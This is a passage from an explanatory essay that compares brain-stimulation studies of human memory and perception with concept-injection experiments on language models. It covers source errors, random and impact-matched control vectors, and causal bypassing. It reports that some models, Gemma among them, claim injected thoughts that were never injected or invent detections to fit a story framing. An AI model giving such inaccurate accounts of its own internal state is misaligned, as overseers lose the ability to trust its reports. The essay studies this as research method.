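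Sjöberg argues that the "memories" evoked by current are source errors, because current evokes them in the same places where it causes source errors. The overlap is suggestive, but one would also expect current to evoke real memories in those places. And in a multiple-choice test, anything that disrupts memory will produce wrong choices, whether or not the patient has mistaken a source.

Another reason for doubt is that surgeons have largely stopped seeing these phenomena. They now often stimulate awake patients while removing brain tumours, yet nobody has reported a flashback from such an operation in the past half-century. Curot and colleagues list nine possible explanations. Sjöberg emphasises one of them, that surgeons who find flashbacks interesting ask more about them. Such questions can suggest an experience to patients, but they can also affect where patients decide an experience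 came from. A patient with a vague impression of voices is likely to call it a memory if an expert on the brain expects one.

In 1951 the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie crawled under the table in Penfield's operating theatre to record every word patients said. Soon he was also prompting them to free-associate while Penfield stimulated their brains. Free association is a technique for bringing up memories, so we can't attribute the memories that followed to the current alone.

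Another explanation for the lack of reported flashbacks is that patients in tumour surgery are often counting or naming pictures when surgeons apply the current, so they have little chance to mention a memory.

The psychiatrists George Mahl and Albert Rothenberg described a patient whose case is harder to explain as simple replay. She was 27 and had electrodes in her temporal lobe for more than two weeks. During stimulation, people appeared in her mind and talked to her. Sometimes this felt like a thought, sometimes like a vivid memory, and sometimes almost like a hallucination. We would expect this variation if the current produces an experience and the patient has to work out its source.

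### The case for real memories

The best version of the opposing view is only that current can activate the network the brain normally uses to recall events, and that what comes back may be as patchy as any other memory. This version leaves out the claim that the brain keeps a permanent record of events.

The best evidence that brain stimulation can bring back real memories comes from a man whose surgeons were trying to treat obesity. When they stimulated near the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus, he unexpectedly began to recall events from his life. Nobody was looking for memories, so suggestion is a poor explanation. He also did better on part of a word-pair test with the current on than with it off, and the researchers knew the right answers to that test.

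This case led to trials in Alzheimer's disease. The first had six patients, two of whom reported autobiographical experiences during surgery. *A circuit view of deep brain stimulation in Alzheimer's disease* notes that memory improved over the following year, especially in patients who had vivid experiences and started with milder memory problems. With so few patients, the milder problems alone could explain the greater improvement.

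In a larger trial, researchers stimulated the fornix in 42 patients, and 20 had flashbacks. One patient recalled "helping a guy find something on his property" at 7 volts, and added at 10 volts that it had happened at night around Halloween. The memory seems to have become clearer, but a patient may also add details to a vague scene when asked about it again.

Twenty out of 42 sounds like a lot, but each patient may have had many chances. *Deep brain stimulation for the treatment of Alzheimer's disease* describes a study of such flashbacks in which each patient had two electrodes with four contacts each, and the clinicians raised the voltage in steps of 1 volt, up to 10 volts. Testing every contact at every step would make 80 settings. If patients falsely reported a flashback at just 1 percent of settings, more than half of them would report at least one:

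1 − (1 − 0.01)^80 = 55 percent

False alarms probably don't explain everything, however. According to the same review, 87 percent of the flashbacks in the trial of 42 patients came from the upper contacts on the electrodes. Unless the clinicians tested those contacts far more often, the location of the current mattered, so the current had some effect. But source errors would also depend on location, so this pattern doesn't rule them out.

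The trial found no stable improvement on memory tests for the group as a whole, which Sjöberg considers awkward for anyone who thinks that flashbacks come from enhanced recall. But an average can hide patients who benefited. Ríos, Oxenford and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal deep brain stimulation sites and networks for stimulation of the fornix*, studied 46 patients and found that those who improved tended to be the ones in whom the current reached particular fibres. Alzheimer's disease also gets worse with time. In the same 46 patients, average scores on a standard scale of impairment rose from 18.5 to 23.6 in a year. Stimulation could bring back a real memory of one evening in October without slowing that decline.

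Each view is probably right about some patients. J. V. was more likely explaining a sound, and the man treated for obesity was more likely remembering.

Settling any single case requires knowing what happened to the patient. Sjöberg stresses that no validated method can reliably distinguish a true memory from a constructed one by the account alone, and there was no film of J. V.'s childhood to check hers against. Asking patients whether the event took place doesn't help, because that judgement is what is in doubt. Researchers could create a record by showing patients short films in the days before stimulation, but this would help only if the current happened to bring back one of the films.

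### Pushing a model with words

Language model researchers have a much better record of what went into the model. They know every word in the conversation and every vector they added, so they can check a model's account of where a concept came from.

In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something about my state is unusual" are true on the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding trials in which only the prompt pushes the model towards a concept. These trials begin with many sentences such as "You are obsessed with sushi" and "The answer to everything is sushi". The researchers then give the usual explanation about injected thoughts but inject nothing.

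They tested five open-weight models: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. In a two-way test, the model had to say whether the researcher had injected a thought. In a three-way test, it could also answer that the researcher had manipulated the prompt. On injected trials, they added the vector over the final line, "Trial 1: What do you detect?". They stopped adding it before the answer in every model except Gemma. They searched over layers and strengths and reported each model's best setting.

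The 70-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen3 passed the two-way test much as Claude had, with few false alarms and a fair number of hits. But they also reported injections on many prompt-only trials. Gemma never reported an injection on ordinary control trials and did so on only 10.9 percent of trials with a real injection, but it reported one on 48.5 percent of prompt-only trials. Qwen2.5 almost never reported anything.

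The two-way test is a little unfair because the model has just been told at length to think about sushi, and "injected thought" is the only available answer that acknowledges this. The three-way test removes this problem, but the models still failed. Llama was near chance and favoured the answer "injection", while Qwen3 mostly answered that nothing had happened.

Singh and colleagues also ran the three-way test with the same content laid out as a conversation. The large Llama answered as follows:

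| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Psychologists have a standard way to score answers of this kind. In the version that *Neuroanatomical correlates of reality monitoring in patients with schizophrenia and auditory hallucinations* describes, patients hear eight words, imagine hearing eight others, and then sort a longer list into "heard", "imagined" and "new". The score for source counts only the words that a patient recognises as old, so poor memory doesn't pass for confusion about the source. The same score for a model is

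A = ½ × [ II / (II + IP) + PP / (PP + PI) ]

where II is the share of injected trials that the model calls injections, IP is the share of injected trials that it blames on the prompt, and PP and PI are the corresponding shares for prompt-only trials. A model that always says "injection" scores 50 percent, and so does one that guesses. The large Llama scores

A = ½ × [ 40.2 / 77.8 + 27.7 / 45.0 ] = 57 percent

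The small Llama scores 52 percent on the same test. Both figures come from the best settings found in a search, so these models have at most a weak ability to identify the source.

On prompt-only trials, a model could answer correctly just by reading the prompt. The large Llama said "nothing" on 55 percent of them, but this was a failure of reading and is weak evidence about introspection. The injected trials are more informative because the prompt contained no sentences about the concept, so a model that had noticed the concept could have ruled out the prompt as its source. Llama named the prompt as the source almost as often as the injection.

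The large Llama did best when the vector was added at layer 2 of 80, where adding a vector is not very different from changing the words, so confusing the two is almost understandable. The team also tried later layers, and the model did no better overall. But that may be because it detected fewer injections, so we can't tell whether it mistook the source of those it did detect just as often.

### The right concept from the wrong place

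A prompt also changes a model's internal state. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, its activations moved towards the vector for aquariums. Twenty sentences about sushi presumably have a similar effect. A model that reads its own state correctly would then find sushi in both kinds of trial, but that state need not indicate how sushi got there. A model that failed for this reason would have access to its state but be confused about the source.

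Singh and colleagues accept this possibility, writing that a real monitor could represent the content of its states while being "oblivious to their provenance". They conclude that the reports give no evidence of tracking interventions in particular, and the reply does not affect that conclusion. If the reply is right, "I detect an injected thought about sushi" is at best reliable about the sushi, not about the injection.

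The reply also needs separate evidence that the model reads its internal state at all. Trials that use only a prompt can't provide this evidence, because the word "sushi" is in the text and the model could be answering from that.

*Latent Introspection* offers some support. In one version of that experiment, the researchers falsely told the model that they had finetuned its weights (changed them by further training) to favour a concept. The model did no worse with this false story. When it was also given a document arguing that introspection is possible, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on real and control trials) was 84 percent with the false story and 70 percent with the true one. It also did well, at 68 to 84 percent, when the question mentioned no mechanism and only asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient".

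This is how a model would behave if it could detect a concept but not its origin. But the concept might also directly affect the model's answer to the vague question without the model representing anything about its own state. The team did not test whether the model could distinguish an injection from a manipulated prompt.

### Thoughts, text and pictures

Lindsey's own test of whether models can tell thoughts from text had a more encouraging result. He makes his vectors from activations produced by text, so he worried that injecting one might make a model "read" words that weren't there. He showed models an ordinary sentence and added the vector for an unrelated word, such as "bread", only on the sentence's tokens. In one prompt he asked the model what word it was thinking about, and in another he asked it to repeat the sentence.

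He used 50 pairs of sentences and words. A trial counted as a success if the model repeated the sentence exactly and another model, choosing from a list of ten words, matched its "thought" to the injected one. Random guessing would match the thought 10 percent of the time. All the Claude models scored well above that, and Opus 4 and 4.1 scored highest. Opus 4.1 did best when the word was injected about two thirds of the way through the model, the same depth as in the main experiment. Removing "Answer immediately" from the prompt made the Opus models substantially worse.

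So an injected concept doesn't have to overwrite the text. This doesn't contradict what Singh and colleagues found, because Lindsey's questions specified whether the model should report the sentence or a thought. A model can copy a sentence when asked for the sentence, and name a steered word when asked for a thought, without distinguishing their sources. Lindsey doesn't find the result particularly surprising.

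In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested six models that can process images as well as text. On each trial, the model had to name the main object in the picture, say whether the researcher had injected a thought, and name the thought. Only Gemma 3 named injected concepts more often than ordinary steering would explain, so its results are the clearest.

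On 34.7 percent of trials with a plain grey picture, Gemma correctly reported the injected concept as a thought and not as something it saw. On 22.7 percent, it named the concept as the object in the picture. This mistake became more common with stronger injections, rising from 0 percent of trials at half the usual strength to 51 percent at double strength.

The place of the injection mattered even more. When the team added vectors made from pictures at the point where the model processes the image, Gemma reported seeing the object on almost half of the trials and reported an injected thought on at most 2 percent. It treated the meaningful content injected there as part of the picture. Random vectors added in the same place at high strength led it to report an injection on up to 46 percent of trials, but never to name an object that wasn't there.

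These results resemble human source errors, in which people mistake a vivid mental image for something they saw, but part of the resemblance may be superficial. A grey picture contains no object to name, and the model states what it sees before it says anything about thoughts. Steering could make it answer "pizza" at that point without the model judging where the idea came from.

Gemma also made the reverse mistake. When the team reworded the prompt and injected nothing, Gemma reported an injected thought on 93 percent of pictures. It named "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. Those associations may well have been active in the model, in which case it identified the content correctly but wrongly attributed it to the researcher.

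Other changes in wording also affected the reported source. The standard prompt includes a sentence explaining that an injected thought is separate from the image. Without that sentence, correct thought reports fell from 34.7 to 10 percent, and reports of seeing the concept rose from about 23 to 65 percent.

### Asking where it came from

To test whether a subject can recognise an intervention, researchers should include trials in which the same content arrives by an ordinary route, and ask the subject where it came from. With patients, this could mean playing a faint recorded voice on some sham trials and asking whether they heard, remembered or imagined it. If patients often call the recording a memory, then their reports of "memories" during stimulation are weak evidence of what the current did.

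With a model, the ordinary route should be less conspicuous than repeated orders to talk about sushi. A passage about baking will bring up bread without making it obvious that anyone is manipulating the prompt. The researcher can adjust the passage until the activations point towards "bread" about as strongly as they do under injection, as measured by *s* from the discussion of suggestion. The answer options should include "I can't tell", and the researcher should report A alongside the detection rate.

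If the concept "bread" is prominent on an injected trial but the word isn't in the text, the model can still infer the injection by elimination. To prevent this, the researcher can use a passage that mentions bread and trumpets equally often, inject one of the two, and ask which one was injected, so that chance is 50 percent. The researcher then repeats the trial but asks which of the two the passage mentions more. Suppose bread was injected. If the model answers "bread" to both questions, it has detected the concept but mistaken its source. If it names bread as the injected concept but answers that the passage mentions both equally, it has distinguished the injection from the text.

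## A particular change or any disturbance at all

A model's report is specific if it depends on which state the intervention changed, not merely on whether something was disturbed. A model might reliably answer yes after an injection of "bread" but answer yes just as often after any other disturbance of the same size. Its answer would then indicate that something had been disturbed without identifying the injected concept.

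Specificity of place means that the report changes when the researcher moves the same current to another site, or the same vector to another layer or part of the text. Specificity of strength means that the report grows and shrinks with the intervention. Specificity of content means that the report matches what the altered state represents. For two states X and Y, it can be written as

c = P(reports X | X changed) − P(reports X | Y changed)

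A general tendency to say yes, or to give a default answer such as "apple", cancels out in the subtraction only if it adds the same amount to both terms. That requires the two changes to be equally disruptive, which is hard to arrange.

### Predicting the report from a recording

The electrodes used to stimulate the brain can also record from it. Researchers can therefore show a patient pictures and note what a site responds to before stimulating it. The recording lets them predict what the patient will report during stimulation without relying on anything the patient has said.

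Location is the easiest thing to predict. In *Linking Electrical Stimulation of Human Primary Visual Cortex*, Winawer and Parvizi (2016) tested five sites in four patients. Each site in primary visual cortex responds to one patch of the visual field, which they located by recording from the site while patterns moved across a screen. They then stimulated the site, and the patient outlined the resulting flash of light on the screen. The outlines overlapped well with the predicted patch at four sites but hardly overlapped at the fifth, near the centre of gaze, probably because the patches there are too small to measure accurately.

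The patients reported nothing on 13 sham trials, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. But the small number matters less than usual, because a patient who only imagined a flash wouldn't know where to draw it.

Colour allows a similar test. In 2008 Murphey and colleagues studied one patient with an electrode over a colour-selective area. The site responded most strongly to blue-purple, and stimulating it made the patient see blue-purple. With only one site, the match could be luck, particularly if current tends to produce bluish light wherever it is applied. In a follow-up, *Color Perception Matches Selectivity in Human Early Visual Cortex* (2019), Wang, Luo and colleagues measured colour preference in early visual cortex by both recording and stimulating, and the two again agreed.

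Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues (2012), in *Electrical Stimulation of Human Fusiform Face-Selective Regions Distorts Face Perception*, used brain scans and recordings to find sites in one patient's right fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain, that responded to faces. Two of the sites lay half an inch apart, according to Medical Xpress' *Precisely targeted electrical brain stimulation alters perception of faces, study finds* (2012). During stimulation, the patient told the doctor "your face metamorphosed" and said the doctor's nose sagged to the left. The team checked that the effect came back with repeated stimulation, and that it didn't appear with sham stimulation or when the patient looked at objects. Their prediction was fairly loose, since the recordings implied that something about faces would change but not what.

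The most convincing case involves two predictions in the same person. Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017), in *Facephenes and rainbows*, recorded from a patient with electrodes along his fusiform gyri and found several neighbouring sites that preferred faces and a nearby one that preferred colour. Stimulating the face sites made him see a face on whatever he was looking at, and stimulating colour sites made him see rainbows. The objects, which included an orange football and a featureless box according to Discover's *Facephenes*, otherwise looked unchanged. Each kind of site serves as a control for the other, because a patient who was simply inclined to report something odd would have had no reason to say "face" for one site and "rainbow" for another.

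### When the prediction fails

Larger studies of the fusiform gyrus gave less clear-cut results. *Electrical Stimulation of the Left and Right Human Fusiform Gyrus*, by Rangarajan, Hermes and colleagues, covers ten patients, five with electrodes on the right side and five on the left. Recordings showed 13 face-selective sites on the right and 12 on the left. Patients looked at a real person's face during stimulation and described any change. All five patients with electrodes on the right reported changes to faces, and none of those with electrodes on the left did. If side made no difference, the chance of this split would be 1 in 252.

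Most of the patients stimulated on the left noticed something, such as twinkling, coloured lights or a circle of light above an eyebrow. They are a better control than sham trials because they experienced a visual disturbance while looking at a face, with the same instructions. One of them still said "Face remained the same", so such a disturbance isn't enough to make people say that the face has changed.

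The split depends partly on how the reviewers sorted the answers. One patient stimulated on the left said once that a face had turned pale, and another time that one side of a face had become lighter. The reviewers counted both as general visual changes, but someone else might have counted them as changes to the face.

Selectivity for faces also failed to predict the effect of stimulation on the left side, where 12 sites responded selectively to faces but stimulating them didn't change how faces looked. Even on the right, how selective a single site was didn't predict the effect of stimulating it, though the sites where stimulation changed how faces looked were more selective on average.

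Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues (2020), in *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, stimulated 52 fusiform sites in a new group of patients. Stimulation distorted how patients saw faces at 6 of the 24 face-selective sites and 3 of the 28 others. Sham stimulation never did this. A gap at least this large in the predicted direction would arise by chance about one time in six, even if we treat the sites as independent. Position predicted these effects better than selectivity did, since all nine effective sites were among the 31 towards the back of the gyrus rather than the 21 further forward.

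In *Perceiving electrical stimulation of identified human visual areas*, Murphey and Maunsell (2009) found that patients rarely detected stimulation of the face area, and when they did, they described simple shapes and colours rather than faces. The review *Playing the electric light orchestra* notes the same disagreement across the literature, with some studies reporting faces and scenes and others only spots. Rangarajan's team suggest that the result depends on what the patient is doing, so that people looking at a face see it distorted and people looking at a blank surface may hallucinate one. That could explain why some studies missed the effect. It also means that a report about faces may come partly from the face in front of the patient, although this can't explain why Schalk's patient saw one on a box.

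### What else the current reaches

Researchers can locate the source of an effect only as precisely as they know where the current went. Winawer and Parvizi projected each patient's outlines back onto the map of the visual cortex to estimate how much tissue the current had affected. At the higher settings, the affected area measured up to a square centimetre and extended well beyond the edge of the electrode.

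Schrouff's team use this estimate to explain their three unexpected sites. All three were next to face-selective sites, so the current probably reached those too. This is plausible, and two of the three also showed a weak preference for faces. But this kind of explanation can account for almost any failed prediction. Testing it would require counting how many of the 25 ineffective non-selective sites were also next to face-selective ones. If most were, being close to a face-selective site wouldn't explain much.

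The effects of stimulation also spread along the brain's connections. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* describes a patient in whom stimulating any of four face-selective regions weakened the preference for faces in distant regions, including some in the other hemisphere. So a patient's report can depend on which site is stimulated without describing activity at that site.

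After-discharges make this problem worse because they can spread, so the patient may be describing effects from somewhere else in the brain. A patient with epilepsy may also recognise the feeling of a seizure starting. Rangarajan's team watched the recordings during stimulation and dropped any trial with an after-discharge. They also dropped trials in which the current stimulated the membranes around the brain.

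Spread and after-discharges both become more likely at higher currents, so the best evidence for specificity comes from the weakest current that reliably produces a report. One of Rangarajan's patients noticed nothing on sham trials or at 2 milliamps. At 4 milliamps she thought an eye might have looked different, "but maybe that was just me". At 6 she described faces as more masculine, with larger noses. A much higher current would have made her more certain, but with less clarity about which tissue was responsible.

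A steering vector for "bread" will probably overlap with directions for flour, breakfast and food in general, even though it doesn't spread to neighbouring numbers. Each later layer then processes these directions and passes on the result. Using the weakest effective strength is therefore good practice with models too.

### Random vectors of equal length

To test whether a model responds to the content of an injected concept vector, researchers usually compare it with a random vector of the same length, injected in the same place. If the model reports the concept vector more often than the random one, its answer seems to depend on more than the size of the disturbance.

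When Lindsey ran this control on Opus 4.1, the model rarely detected random vectors even at the highest strength he used, and never at lower strengths. The model appears to detect meaningful content much better than noise.

Lindsey also injected the negatives of concept vectors, which have the same length but point the opposite way. Because he made each concept vector by subtracting an average over many other words, its negative has no obvious meaning. At strength 4, the negatives were about as effective as the concept vectors. With random and negative vectors, the words that the model claimed to notice included "mirror", "Pennsylvania" and "awareness". Lindsey saw no pattern in these words and suspects that the model made them up.

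The negated vectors make the first result harder to interpret. Nobody would expect a model to recognise "not bread, relative to other words" as a thought, yet that vector triggered detection about as well as "bread" did. Both vectors lie along the same line through activation space, one that the model uses. Perhaps the model detects a large change along any line it uses, and random vectors fail because they mostly point in other directions.

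In a space with n dimensions, a random vector of length 1 typically extends only about 1/√n along any particular direction. For a model with 3,584 numbers per token, that is about 0.017. Suppose that later layers rely mainly on 100 directions. Typically, only about 17 percent of a random vector's length, or √(100/3,584), would lie within those directions, while a concept vector might lie almost entirely within them. The concept vector would then disturb the computation far more than a random vector of equal length. So when a model fails to detect the random vector, the reason may be that the vector barely affected the computation.

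Random vectors can trigger reports when they do affect the model. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added random vectors to Gemma's activations as it processed an image, the strong ones triggered reports.

### Matching the disturbance

An impact-matched control fixes this by using a random vector that disturbs the model's output as much as the real intervention does. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) included this control in OWMI, a framework for altering a model's computation while it works on ordinary benchmark questions and then asking whether anything changed. OWMI also includes sham trials and an observer, a second copy of the model that is given only the text.

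Ferrara measures impact by how much an intervention changes the probabilities of the next token. If p is a token's probability without the intervention, q its probability with it, and m the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

J = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

summed over all possible tokens. It is zero if the probabilities don't change. If a model that was 90 percent likely to write one word and 10 percent likely to write another becomes equally likely to write either, J is about 0.10.

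The calibration then goes as follows:

1. Run a set of prompts without any intervention and record the probabilities.
2. Run them again with the real intervention and take the average J.
3. Inject a random direction at the same site instead, and adjust its strength until the average J is the same.

This worked well in Qwen2.5-7B, where the average J was 0.234 for the real intervention and 0.231 for the random one. In Mistral-7B, the search overshot. The average J was 0.057 for the real intervention and 0.080 for the random direction, so the control did about 40 percent more damage. For the other six models, the only controls were random directions of a fixed length.

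The control disturbed Mistral more than the real intervention did. If Mistral had still reported the real intervention more often, that would have been stronger evidence of specificity than the same result with an exactly matched control. But it reported the two equally often, so the control's extra disturbance could be hiding a specific response.

The impact-matched control has also been of little use so far, because none of the eight models could tell real interventions from shams, and Qwen said on practically every trial that nothing had changed. The control is most useful when a model does report interventions and the question is why. Ferrara's interventions also didn't correspond to named concepts, so OWMI couldn't score whether a model correctly identified what had changed. The control would be more informative if applied to concept injection in a model like Opus 4.1 or the large Qwen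 that Lederman and Mahowald tested.

Matching by output has its own weaknesses. Models sometimes compensate in later layers for damage in earlier ones, so two interventions can affect the output equally even if their internal effects are very different. A random vector may need to be very long to reach the required J, which could push the activations far outside their normal range and make the control easier to detect than the concept. The researcher should measure J on neutral text rather than on the answer to the detection question. Otherwise, if the concept vector makes the model say yes, that change would count as impact, and the calibration would adjust the control until it had a similar effect.

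Other concept vectors avoid some of these problems. A researcher can inject "bread" on some trials and "trumpets" on others, at strengths chosen to give the same J. Both vectors lie along directions the model uses, and c then measures whether the concept the model names changes with the one injected. c must still be compared with the baseline described under confabulation, because steering can make the injected word appear in an answer on any topic.

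### An invented example

Suppose a researcher runs 200 trials in each of four conditions, asking the model each time whether it detects an injected thought. The numbers are made up:

| Condition | Average J on neutral text | Yes answers | d′ of the concept vector against this condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham | 0 | 2% | 1.80 |
| Random vector, equal length | 0.02 | 6% | 1.30 |
| Random vector, impact-matched | 0.15 | 38% | 0.05 |
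| Concept vector | 0.15 | 40% | – |

In the third row, a random vector that disturbed the model as much as the concept did produced nearly as many yes answers. The equal-length random vector in the second row had barely affected the model, so the first two rows don't show that the model can tell injected concepts from noise.

The researcher can conclude that injection changes the answer, and that most of the effect doesn't depend on the concept. The model might be detecting a general disturbance, which would still be a fact about its own processing. But the concept vector and the matched random vector might both just make the model more likely to answer yes, so the researcher also needs to ask the control questions from the discussion of yes-bias while injecting the random vector.

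The researcher cannot conclude that the concept makes no difference. With 200 trials per condition, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap between 40 and 38 percent runs from about −8 to +12 points. Narrowing it to ±5 points would take about 730 trials per condition. These figures concern only detection. If the model names "bread" on 15 percent of the bread trials and on 1 percent of the matched random ones, information about the content has reached the answer, regardless of what caused the model to say yes.

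### Varying the strength

A single strength can't show whether a report follows the size of the change. At three of their five sites, Winawer and Parvizi asked patients to rate each flash from 0 to 10 while varying the current, the length and frequency of the pulses, and how long they lasted. Ratings were always 1 or 2 when the total charge was below 10 microcoulombs and always 9 or 10 above 100. In between, they ranged from 1 to 9. The curves that best fitted the ratings had the form

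rating = b × charge^m

with m between 0.17 and 0.44, so ten times the charge multiplied the rating by only about 1.5 to 2.8.

A rising curve is weak evidence of specificity by itself, since a stronger current disturbs everything more. Separating the frequency of the pulses from the charge in each pulse was more useful. The area of cortex inferred from the patients' outlines depended on both frequency and charge, but their ratings depended only on frequency. If patients had been reporting a single overall sense of disturbance, the area and the ratings should have depended on the same settings.

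In models, the rate of reports stops rising once the injection is strong enough to make the text incoherent. In Lindsey's experiment, the best strength also differed between concepts. Each concept needs to be tested at its own series of strengths, because averaging over concepts at a fixed strength mixes injections that are too weak to detect with others that are already causing damage.

Ferrara proposes using such a series to estimate how much of the detection could come from visible effects on the output. Let g be the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. One measures g at several strengths, extends the curve to the point where J reaches zero, and calls the value there g₀. The share of detection that disappears along with the effect on the output is

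λ = 1 − g₀ / (average g)

If g averages 20 percentage points and g₀ is 5, then λ is 75 percent. A clearly positive g₀ would be strong evidence that the model monitors its internal state, because it would be reporting changes that hardly affect what it writes. A g₀ of zero would be much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Lowering the steering strength shrinks the internal change as well as J, so a model that monitored its state but needed a minimum signal would also stop reporting.

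Ferrara mentions an earlier experiment that asked models for graded numerical self-reports at a series of strengths. Numerical ratings can reveal shifts too small to change a yes-or-no answer. Researchers can also avoid the randomness of sampled answers by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. Hahami and colleagues varied injection strength too, but they asked models which of two sentences had the stronger injection instead of asking for a rating.

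A rating can still reflect general disturbance. To separate the two, a researcher could inject "bread" at strength α and "trumpets" at strength β, vary them independently, and ask the model to rate from 0 to 10 how strongly bread is present in its processing. Over the range where the model stays coherent, the ratings might roughly fit

rating = r₀ + kα + lβ

If the rating reflects only how much the injection disturbs the model, k and l will be about equal once the two vectors are matched for impact. If the rating is specific to bread, k will be clearly positive and l close to zero. The researcher should then repeat the test with the same injections, but ask the model how strongly bread is present in the thoughts of a stranger it knows nothing about. If k is just as large for the stranger, the injection is raising any number the model gives for bread, and the rating isn't specific to the model's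 own state.

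## Did the report pass through the state?

A researcher might steer a model towards "sad", ask how it feels, and get the answer that it is sad. As in Lindsey's "love" example, the steering could have produced the word without any part of the model detecting the model's state.

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, gave this problem its name. Changing a state to see whether the report changes is a sound test only if the intervention affects the report by way of the state:

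intervention → state → report

Causal bypassing occurs when the intervention has a second route:

intervention → report

They give three examples. Further training that makes a model risk-seeking may also store the fact "I am risk-seeking", which the model would keep reporting even if it stopped being risk-seeking. A hint in a prompt may change a model's reasoning and, separately, lead it to mention the hint. Injecting a vector for "bread" may make a model say that it is thinking about bread simply because the vector makes it talk about bread.

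The "bread" and "sad" cases involve direct leakage, the simplest kind of bypassing, in which the perturbation itself pushes the words of the answer. A model computes the logit of each token *t* by multiplying its final activations with a vector *u* for that token. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, part of an injected vector can reach the end unchanged. If we ignore some rescaling, its direct contribution to the logit is

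leak(t) = α (u_t · v)

With α = 4 and u · v = 0.5 for the word "sad", the logit rises by 2, which makes "sad" about seven times more likely relative to a word the vector doesn't affect. Leaks can also be indirect, for instance when a later layer turns any trace of an emotion into words for it.

Strictly speaking, even this leak passes through the altered activations. If "the state" means only that the vector is present, then every effect of the vector passes through the state by definition. Asking whether a report bypassed the state makes sense only once the researcher has said what the report is about, such as being sad or having noticed a change, and what in the model would count as that sadness or noticing.

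### Is a yes safer than a name?

Morris and Plunkett think that naming the injected concept is highly vulnerable to bypassing. A 2026 Anthropic experiment, described in Laserson's *Can Claude Feel An Injected Thought?*, illustrates the problem. The researchers wrote the start of Claude's answer, which said that it had detected an injected thought, and left Claude to supply the word. Claude said "elephant", the most prominent concept in a set of internal representations the team had identified. When they overwrote "elephant" with "lightning", Claude said "lightning". Laserson takes this as a sign that Claude can read a kind of memory location. But changing these representations also changes Claude's answers to ordinary questions, so the new concept may have produced the word without Claude reading anything about itself.

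Detection might not avoid the problem, as Morris and Plunkett came to accept. They had seen no way for a vector for text in capital letters to produce a "yes" directly, because it has nothing to do with the idea of being injected. A reader of their post then suggested one, using the example of a playwright who has bet $1,000 on working the word "aardvark" into a play. In one scene, Penfield stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether she feels anything. The playwright has her say yes, she sees an aardvark, but the "yes" is there only to introduce the word. A steered model might say yes for the same reason, since models can plan a few words ahead.

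Lindsey's variant, which let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing, already counted against this explanation. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3 and a large Qwen model with a prompt that rewards detection but penalises any mention of a concept, so the model has no reason to claim a detection just to introduce one. Both models still detected some injections and raised no false alarms. The paper also presented the experiment as a story in which an AI reports on its internal state. Gemma did invent detections to fit the story, but apparently doesn't do so in the standard conversation.

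### Did the dots look different?

Neuroscientists faced the same problem with monkeys, which can't describe what they see. In 1990, Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated MT, an area of visual cortex where neighbouring neurons respond to the same direction of motion. They first recorded which direction the neurons at a site responded to most strongly. The monkey then watched a cloud of dots, some drifting together and the rest moving at random, and reported the direction of the drift by looking at one of two targets. On a random half of the trials, the team applied a 10-microamp current to the site.

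The current made monkeys choose the neurons' preferred direction more often. *The Neuroscience of Consciousness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, equates the effect to having another 7 to 20 percent of the dots move that way. The monkeys earned juice only for reporting the dots correctly, so they gained nothing by reporting the current. The effect was also very local. According to *Playing the electric light orchestra*, it vanished when the electrode moved about a tenth of a millimetre. It also vanished when the team raised the current to 80 microamps, which made the monkeys worse at the task overall.

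None of this shows whether the dots looked different. The current might have changed what the monkey saw, or it might have pushed the choice of target at a later stage, which would be a form of bypassing. Several experiments have tried to separate the two:

- Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003), in *Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions*, measured how quickly monkeys decided. Stimulation sped up choices of the preferred direction and slowed choices of the opposite one, as extra moving dots would. But stimulating an area closer to the eye-movement decision also changes both choices and their timing, so speed alone can't locate the effect.
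- In another task, the monkey could report any direction instead of choosing between two. *A Common Cortical Circuit Mechanism for Perceptual Categorical Discrimination and Veridical Judgment* notes that stimulation could still pull the answer towards the neurons' preferred direction. The effect therefore isn't just a push towards one of two targets.
- *A causal role for V5/MT neurons coding motion-disparity conjunctions* (2013) used a see-through cylinder made of dots, which seems to rotate one way or the other depending on which surface looks nearer. Dots move in both directions at once, so a plain signal for rightward motion wouldn't favour either rotation. The researchers stimulated neurons that respond to particular combinations of motion and depth, and this biased the monkeys' judgements.

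The most useful test measured confidence by letting monkeys decline to bet on their judgement and take a smaller but certain reward. Suppose the dots drift left while the current biases the monkey towards choosing right. If the current adds evidence of rightward motion, the two partly cancel, and the monkey should take the certain reward more often. If the current only diverts the eyes at the last moment, the monkey should take the certain reward about as often as it would without stimulation. *Playing the electric light orchestra* reports that stimulation again acted like added visual motion.

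The current probably acts before the decision, as evidence that the monkey then weighs. The behaviour can't show whether the monkey is conscious of that evidence, because an unconscious visual signal could influence both the choice and the bet. Newsome has said that you could know everything about how the neurons encode and transmit information and still not know what the monkey experiences.

### Replacing a touch with current

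In 1998, Romo and colleagues had monkeys compare two vibrations on a fingertip, one to three seconds apart, and report whether the second was faster or slower. On some trials, the team replaced the second vibration with pulses of current in the part of the cortex that handles touch, and the monkeys did about equally well. In 2000, the team replaced the first vibration instead, and the monkeys could also remember the current and compare it with what came next.

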